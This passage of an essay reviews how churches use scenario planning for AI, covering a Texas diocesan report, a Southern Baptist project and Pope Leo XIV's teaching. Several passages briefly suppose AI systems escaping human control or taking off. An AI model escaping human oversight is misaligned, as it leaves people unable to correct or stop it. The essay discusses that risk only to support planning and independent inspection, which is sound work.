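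Cervantes also said that, unlike science fiction writers, the institute bases its futures on present evidence. This keeps the stories credible, but it makes unprecedented events easy to leave out. The institute could still include superintelligence by starting from a present-day signal, such as METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

In the chapter on faith, people in 2035 use AI as a spiritual counsellor, a creative partner and an evangelist. Some religious groups treat its use as a sin. Others use it without limit, for everything from writing sermons to persuading members to give more. Still others use it with restraint, and their leaders examine their own beliefs in long conversations with chatbots.

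The chapter ends with an imaginary advice column. A man writes that his chatbot, Ben, has asked to be baptised because it is worried about its soul. Three invented priests reply. The first would refuse, arguing that AI has no soul and cannot sincerely profess faith. The second would consider it if the AI showed self-awareness, moral reasoning and a sincere wish for God. The third proposes a separate ritual of blessing. This is the most useful part of the chapter because it gives a parish a specific request and three different answers to debate.

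Superintelligence appears only in the chapter's list of drivers, which includes the view of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that it may be years away rather than decades. The story does not follow this up. In the story's 2035, AI has changed how people pray and think, but churches still write newsletters and run fundraising campaigns. If Altman is right, the diocese could have been living with superintelligence for several years by then.

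Churches choose differently in the three religious responses, but AI develops the same way in all of them. Diocesan leaders who use them to ask which group they would rather join therefore can't compare how well each response would work if AI progress stalled in 2027 or accelerated sharply in 2030.

The report also needed better checking. Johansen and colleagues credit their institute with a "remarkable track record for accuracy" but give no figures with the claim. Their fictional narrator in 2035 calls the institute's 2025 forecast accurate, which is not evidence that it is. They also make an arithmetic mistake. They write that the computing power a language model needs for a given result halves every eight months, and conclude that models become three times as good for their cost in two years. Two years contain three halvings, so the correct figure is eight times (2 × 2 × 2).

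They are more candid about whether anyone uses such work. The institute wrote a similar forecast for a group of Episcopal parishes in 2008, and they admit that it had limited impact because the church had so many other troubles. The Texas report closes with "discerning questions", which have no yes-or-no answer. These are good for reflection, but a diocese that wants the report to have more effect than the 2008 forecast should add a question it can settle by a vote, such as whether to build a new church in 2028.

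### Four futures for Southern Baptist giving

Southern Baptist churches have pooled money for missions and seminaries since 1925 through a fund called the Cooperative Program. Chris Forbes, a consultant, studied the fund's future for a doctorate at a Southern Baptist seminary. His Future Commission 2050 was an independent project, despite its official-sounding name.

The Future Commission 2050 Project's *Future Commission 2050 Executive Summary* describes how it worked. Forbes surveyed pastors across the country, then brought 24 Baptist leaders together for a series of workshops. Between workshops, the leaders looked for examples of change in eight fields, including technology, economics and spiritual life. They found 550 of these signals, or about 23 each. From the survey, the signals and the workshops, the project identified seven drivers, such as economic instability, a change of generations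 and distrust of institutions. The leaders then wrote four storylines:

- *Decades of Decay*: the fund survives, but donations shrink and few younger leaders take part.
- *The Unraveling Thread*: trust collapses, churches stop giving through one fund, and national ministries restructure or close.
- *A New Era of Stewardship*: a new generation of leaders makes giving more transparent and revives cooperation.
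- *Preferred Future*: the fund is once more the main way to pay for missions, and churches can see online what their money achieves.

This is the only one of the three Protestant exercises that sets out alternative futures for the same institution. A state convention could test its budget against all four futures, but the two hopeful ones are hard to tell apart because both rely on transparency, shared beliefs and willing young leaders. The last scenario is normative and has its own chapter in the summary, which suggests that the authors favor it.

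The stories also depend mostly on how Baptists behave. If AI took away a third of church members' wages, donations would fall even if everyone fully trusted the convention. The project's technology driver covers digital tools, donors who expect quick feedback, and algorithms that influence what believers read, but not superintelligence or AI that replaces workers. A fifth story, about lost wages, would be easy to add and would test the fund against something its supporters cannot fix by behaving better.

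Many of the 24 leaders were already promoting the fund, and the summary describes no review by people who had stopped giving to it. It quotes praise from two prominent Baptists, including the president of the seminary where Forbes earned his doctorate. It recommends that churches discuss the stories and advertises workshops that Forbes sells, but reports no decision by any Baptist body.

### What papal teaching adds

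On 15 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a major papal letter) on protecting the human person in the age of AI. He published it ten days later. A commentary also titled *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) reports that he created a commission on AI from seven Vatican institutions the day after he signed the encyclical. On 30 October, he returned to the encyclical's themes in a speech to a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life.

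Leo XIV's speech (2026), *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, makes five points. The first is that the future of AI "is not pre-determined", in the English version quoted by Marcus (2026) in *Report from the Vatican*. Scenario planners start from the same belief. Leo concludes from it that people have a moral duty to guide AI, change it and sometimes reject its uses. But a parish council has almost no influence over what AI companies build, so in most of its own planning it should treat the technology as an outside force.

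The teaching is most useful when a group has to decide which outcomes are good. Leo's five points translate fairly easily into questions about a scenario:

| Leo's point | Question about the scenario |
|---|---|
| A reliable system that serves people is worth more than a powerful one nobody can control | Can anyone predict and control the systems that people depend on? |
| Machines are tools, not persons | When an AI system harms someone, which human being is responsible? |
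| People must never delegate certain decisions | Who decides about life, freedom and the use of force? |
| AI should serve the common good | Who gets the new treatments, knowledge and opportunities, and who is left out? |
| Principles need institutions that can apply them | Who can inspect the systems, challenge a decision and order a remedy? |

Suppose a scenario in which AI cures most cancers, but a single company chooses who gets the cures. A hospital that scored this future only on health would rate it highly. Including the fourth and fifth questions would lower the score, and the hospital might then insist on different terms before sharing patient data with such a company.

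Papal teaching does not provide scenarios. Leo's speech contains no timelines or chains of events, and it does not describe what a Catholic hospital should do in 2032 if governments have failed to create the institutions he wants. A group could learn from his principles what to hope for, but it would also need scenarios to know what to prepare for.

A Catholic group could also mistake Leo's moral statement about machines for a prediction. When Leo calls machines tools, he means that they have no body or experience, feel neither joy nor pain, and should not have legal personality. Vinge denied that a superhuman machine would be humanity's tool, but he was talking about who would control it. The two claims are compatible because a system with no inner life could still escape human control. The group can therefore keep Leo's view in every scenario and still vary whether people remain in charge.

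Leo also told reporters in September that he was not in "panic mode" over the more extreme fears about AI, but that people should take the experts' concerns seriously (Mares, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears*). Writing one scenario in which those experts turn out to be right would be a way to do that without agreeing with them.

### Questions from other traditions

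The questions in these exercises come from Christianity, and some would make little sense in other religions. Johansen and colleagues do mention one Muslim case, from the Iranian city of Qom, where the head of a state-linked organisation said that AI could help senior clerics issue a fatwa, a ruling on religious law, in five hours instead of 50 days. A scenario exercise could easily start from this use of AI, comparing a future in which clerics check every ruling with one in which believers stop waiting for the clerics and ask the AI themselves.

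Other traditions would begin from their own concerns. A Jewish group might ask whether an AI agent may work through the Sabbath for someone who gave it instructions on Friday. A Buddhist group might care more about whether AI can suffer than about whether it has a soul.

### Five possible uses

The uses in this part are proposals, and all the figures are invented. Participants in Minneapolis talked about joblessness and AI personhood, but the published accounts do not describe any religious body using such a scenario to make a decision.

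The first is pastoral care after job losses. In a hypothetical town, an insurance company employs 600 people, all of whom could lose their jobs to AI. If one in five came to a local church for help, and each needed four long conversations, the church would see 120 people and hold 480 conversations. If the losses were spread over 15 years, that would be eight people and 32 conversations a year, which the clergy could manage. If all the jobs went at once, two clergy who could each fit in five conversations a week would need 48 weeks. Adding 20 trained volunteers who each took on two a week would cut that to under ten weeks.

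The volunteers need training before the layoffs, so the church has to decide early. It should also consider what help would still be useful. A club for job seekers is useful if there are other jobs to find, but in a fast takeoff there may be none. Shared meals, company and worthwhile things to do would help in either case.

A second use is preparing guidance on the moral status of AI. A church can plan for what its members might do without first settling the philosophical question. In one scenario, few people think their chatbot is more than a program. In another, a fifth of the congregation believes theirs has a soul, whatever the church teaches. In a third, the law recognises some AI systems as persons. For each scenario, clergy could agree on what to tell someone like the man who wrote about Ben, and how to say it without humiliating him.

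Most churches teach that baptism is permanent, so a church that baptised an AI system and later changed its mind would have a serious problem. A blessing would commit the church to much less. A church that is unsure could therefore allow a blessing and wait before considering anything more, while one that shares Leo's view could refuse both and concentrate on the person who asked.

Religious schools and hospitals could add their own values to the method that the schools charity used to score its options. This may show that following a principle does far more harm in one future than in another. Leo wants decisions about human life to remain under "effective, informed and responsible" human control. Today, a Catholic hospital can follow that rule by letting doctors overrule the software. Suppose that in 2032 an AI system working alone misdiagnoses 10 of every 1,000 difficult cases, while doctors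 who can overrule it misdiagnose 30 because they sometimes reject its correct answers. Giving doctors the final word would cause 20 extra mistakes per 1,000 cases.

The hospital could keep the rule and accept the mistakes, apply the rule only to decisions such as ending treatment, or define control as the power to audit the system and switch it off. Theologians and doctors would probably disagree about which option is faithful to the teaching, and it would be better for them to have that argument before a patient's life depends on it.

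A fourth use is planning for endowments and pensions, which requires a long horizon. A priest ordained at 28 in 2027 may still be drawing a pension in the 2080s. Suppose a diocese receives $8 million a year from collections and spends 4% of a $100 million endowment, or $4 million, each year. In a takeoff that destroys jobs, collections might fall by half, or $4 million a year. If the diocese had $20 million of its endowment in AI companies and their value tripled, the endowment would grow by $40 million and provide an extra $1.6 million a year, or 40% of the lost collections. If AI stalled and those shares fell by 80%, the diocese would lose only $640,000 of yearly income, at a time when most parishioners still had jobs.

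Such investments could therefore partly insure a church against the loss of its members' wages. They would not help if banks and markets stopped working, so the diocese would still need cash. A church might also have moral objections to profiting from the technology that put its members out of work. Leo says AI must be "disarmed", which could be a reason to avoid companies that make autonomous weapons. Avoiding every AI company would be a much broader decision, and the board should know how much protection it would be giving up.

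Finally, a church could use scenarios to test its public advocacy. Leo called the lack of effective institutions, especially international ones, perhaps the most urgent challenge. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear lines of responsibility, and urged governments to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The Vatican's commission could test the proposal for an international body against several futures. If governments needed five years to set it up, it might work well under gradual change but come too late for a takeoff in 2029. The commission might then also campaign for something faster, such as letting outside inspectors into the leading companies.

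### The singularity as an end-times story

Some people will object that churches should not plan for the singularity because belief in it is a rival religion. Scholars have long pointed out how closely this belief resembles Christian beliefs about the end of the world. Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, called it "Apocalyptic AI" in 2010. In his account, both groups of believers divide the world into good and evil, feel out of place in it, and expect a new world in which purified bodies replace the old ones.

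The parallel is clearest between two bestselling American authors. In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), the evangelical writer Hal Lindsey argued that the Bible predicted current events, and that the last of the predicted events could take place within about 40 years of Israel's founding in 1948. He expected Christ to take believers up into the air, followed by seven years of trouble, a thousand years of peace, and finally a new heaven and earth. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence, people would gain control over their own mortality, and intelligence would eventually fill the universe. Both expected the change within a generation and thought they could predict its stages. Lindsey expected God to cause it while humans did little, whereas Kurzweil expected human technology to start it and superhuman intelligence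 to finish it.

This resemblance to writing about the end of the world is not evidence that superintelligence is impossible. A warning about an epidemic may sound like the account of a biblical plague and still be correct. Likewise, METR's estimate of how fast AI is improving is as reliable as the data behind it, whatever the estimate sounds like.

The comparison is a good reason to ask how people behave when a predicted date passes without the event. Lindsey's 40-year period ended in 1988. Many early Christians expected the dead to rise within a few decades, and later generations adapted their beliefs when this did not happen. Kokotajlo's dates for AGI have changed too, but in both directions, which is healthier than postponing an event whose arrival nobody is allowed to doubt. Anyone who presents a takeoff scenario to a church should be able to say what would persuade them that no takeoff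 is coming.

If a church had believed Lindsey in 1970 and stopped paying into its pension fund, a minister who was then 25 would have reached 65 in 2010 with no pension. A church finance committee that stopped setting money aside today because it expected superintelligence in 2028 would be taking the same kind of risk.

Members may also bring their own end-times beliefs to the exercise. Someone who expects the rapture could take a scenario about losing control of AI as proof that prophecy is coming true, and someone else may dismiss the same scenario because it sounds like a sermon they dislike. Before anyone reads the scenario, the organiser can ask people to write down privately what they believe about the end of the world and whether it could affect their judgement.

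### Planning and trust in providence

Other believers may feel that planning for superintelligence shows too little trust in God. The theologian Patricia Lyons told Paulsen in Minneapolis, "There's nothing AI can do to stop the redemption of the world." But she still wanted churches to approach AI with curiosity and a sense of responsibility for the common good, and without the kind of fear people have of death.

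Being confident about how history ends doesn't help anyone predict what will happen to the insurance company's 600 workers. Churches that trust in God still insure their roofs. The workshop brochure attached to Forbes's summary quotes Proverbs on how plans fail without advice. Rick Warren, one of America's most widely read pastors, considers it futile to speculate about the exact date of Christ's return and tells Christians to get on with their mission. His advice discourages forecasting the end of the world, but not preparing for several possible futures.

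Bob Johansen, who worked on the Texas report, goes further and argues that faith makes people better at facing uncertainty. *Charting a faithful future for artificial intelligence* (Ferguson, 2025) describes a talk in which Johansen said that the future would "reward clarity, but punish certainty". By clarity he means knowing where you want to go while staying flexible about the route. He also quoted the theologian Paul Tillich, who held that the opposite of faith is certainty, not doubt. The argument is attractive, but Johansen, as a futurist, has an obvious interest in it, and many believers would say they are certain about some things.

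The disagreement affects planning when a scenario includes human extinction. Some Christians believe God would never let humanity die out before Christ returns, while others believe people are free to destroy themselves. If members of a group hold the first view but don't say so, they may drop every extinction scenario without explanation. The group should record the belief in its register of assumptions, along with the names of those who reject it. Even if everyone accepts the belief, war, mass unemployment and a loss of human control would still be possible.

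### Lending authority to speculation

A bishop's name on the cover may make a scenario seem more credible than it is. People with very different views of AI already welcome the pope's support. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads an organisation concerned about the dangers of AI, praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership", according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*. Marcus, a well-known critic of companies' claims about their AI, calls Leo by far the clearest thinker on the subject among prominent world leaders.

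Both men can agree with the October speech partly because Leo gave no date or probability for superintelligence. If he had predicted it for 2028, Catholics who doubted the forecast might have started to doubt the moral teaching too. If 2028 then passed without superintelligence, the church would have been wrong along with the forecasters.

Speculation can also acquire a church's authority by accident. The three priests in the Texas advice column are invented, but they have names, titles and parishes in real cities. Anyone who saw that page on its own could believe that a real priest in New York was open to baptising AI. Putting the word "fiction" at the top of the page would prevent this.

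A church also takes a risk if it says nothing about losing control of AI. If it often discusses the use of AI in weapons and sermons, members may assume that their leaders have looked into the danger of losing control and dismissed it. A church can avoid both problems by publishing its teaching and its scenarios separately. The bishop signs the teaching, while the committee signs the scenarios, lists its assumptions and any dissenting members, and gives a date for reviewing the scenarios.

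A church that has worked through scenarios can argue in public debates for measures that would be worthwhile in many futures, without claiming to know which one will happen. For example, independent inspection of AI systems would help catch unfair decisions about loans or benefits if AI progress stalls, and might give early warning of a takeoff if it doesn't.
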